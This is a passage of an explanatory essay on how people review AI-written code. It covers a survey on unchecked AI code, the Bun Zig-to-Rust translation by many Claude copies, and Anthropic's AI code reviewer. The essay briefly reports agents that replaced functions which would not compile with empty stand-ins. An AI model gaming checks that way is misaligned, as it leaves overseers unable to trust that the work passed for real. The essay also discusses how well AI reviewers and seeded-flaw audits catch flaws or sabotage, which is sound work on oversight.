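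A team can run that comparison itself. It would collect seeded flaws that its AI reviewer misses, then have people read the changes that contain them. For half the readings, chosen at random, the reader would see the AI's clean report first. If readers caught 60 of 100 flaws without the report but only 40 of 100 with it, the report would have reduced their catches by a third. The team could then have people write down their own findings on high-risk changes before they open the AI report.

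In a New Relic survey reported in Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, most teams said that they often release AI-written code without checking it line by line. Technology leaders rated this code above their own staff's work at the time of review. Yet a large majority of organisations had at least one production failure tied to AI-written code in the previous six months, and about three in ten had found new security vulnerabilities.

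New Relic sells software for monitoring running programs, so it benefits if companies conclude that review isn't enough. Help Net Security gives no sample size. A company that releases thousands of changes would also expect at least one failure in six months, whoever wrote them. According to the survey, AI-written code causes nearly twice as many critical problems once running as human-written code that colleagues have reviewed. But if much of the AI-written code had no such review, the gap could come as much from the missing review as from the use of AI.

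### Is an unread approval worth having?

Some developers think human approval adds little unless the approver has actually read the code. Peter Steinberger, a developer whom Osmani quotes, says he no longer reads most of his code and looks only at the key parts. On this view, requiring approval for every change delays the work without making flaws more likely to be found if the approver hasn't read the code.

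The signature can even do harm if managers count it as a review. The company might report that people approved 100% of its changes when they had read only a fifth of them. It would then be relying on AI reviewers alone for the rest, without anyone having decided that it should.

However, some reviewers approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and the records at He and colleagues' company don't show which approvals these are. Requiring approval also stops the model that wrote the code from merging it on its own. A person who has to answer for a change may also take more care over it, though this is less plausible when the same person approves dozens a day.

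Both sides could accept the advice of He and colleagues, who want companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The shop could merge colour changes automatically once the tests pass. It would require whoever approves a payments change to record what they read, what they tested and which questions they asked.

### A million lines in 11 days

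Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. In May 2026, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had repeated memory errors, and Rust's compiler automatically rejects code that contains many of these errors.

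The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that translating it to Rust took 11 days from start to merge and added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours to read the added lines, or about a year of full-time work.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically one copy wrote some code, two others tried to find faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate conversations and didn't see the first copy's reasoning. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

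Sumner spent much of his time on the process. He discussed translation rules with Claude for about three hours, read the resulting guide, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. When the agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, he changed their instructions instead of repairing each function. He also told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

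He did read a lot of the code, comparing the two versions side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. Before merging, he confirmed that the whole test suite was running and passing on every platform. On one version of Linux, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks.

Anthropic recommends the same division of labour in its guide to such projects. People look for patterns of failure and write the rules, while AI reviewers and tests deal with individual lines. The guide also advises teams to try their tests on deliberately broken code first. A team without a good test suite can compare the old and new programs directly. Another Anthropic employee, Mike Krieger, did this when he moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He ran seven realistic tasks through both versions and treated any difference as a bug.

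The Bun translation introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, a line of Zig both checked a result and did necessary work. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from finished programs, which removed the work too. Neither the AI reviewers nor the tests caught this.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the tests can't justify merging a million lines that people hadn't reviewed. Andrew Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun abandoned, so he is not a neutral judge. But he points out that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. The 19 errors partly support his objection. However, Rust's compiler provides a check that the Zig version lacked, and Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

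Liu (2026) raised a different objection two days after the merge. No one had fully read the 6,755 recorded changes, so an engineer who has to fix a strange failure six months later may face a system that nobody understands. Sumner answers that the Rust code follows the Zig code so closely that anyone who knew the old version can understand the new one. That is plausible for a direct translation, but it will become less plausible as the team rewrites the code in a more natural Rust style.

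The new version has been part of Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program. Wide use without obvious trouble is encouraging, but it can't rule out rare or hidden flaws.

Most AI-written code doesn't have Bun's advantages. Bun had an old version that showed almost everything the new one should do, and tests that worked on both. The shop's refund feature has no earlier version, so people have to decide what it should do.

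### How Anthropic reviews its own code

Anthropic has the same shortage of reading time in its everyday work. According to its *When AI builds itself*, a Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Claude also writes most of the code, so author and reviewer may share blind spots. At Anthropic, a person decides whether to approve a change.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, to see what the AI reviewer adds. It found that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of these bugs before release. That is a real gain, because the bugs had already escaped the company's checks at the time.

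The same result implies that about two-thirds of the flaws behind the past incidents would have got through both the earlier checks and the AI review. It doesn't measure how many flaws the human reviewers had stopped, because those never caused incidents. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this test. A test on past incidents also doesn't measure how well the AI reviewer would catch sabotage.

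Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing Claude's code instead. If they can't keep up, human review will limit how fast the company can develop AI. That would give Anthropic a strong commercial reason to have people review less of the code. One employee already describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been working on.

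Because their attention is scarce, Anthropic's engineers could start with the cases that an AI agent scores as most worrying, as the person in the company's blind audit did. This works only if the AI gives the dangerous cases high scores, so the engineers would still need to read some randomly chosen changes that Claude had passed. The company could plant flaws among those changes to find out how many its engineers catch.
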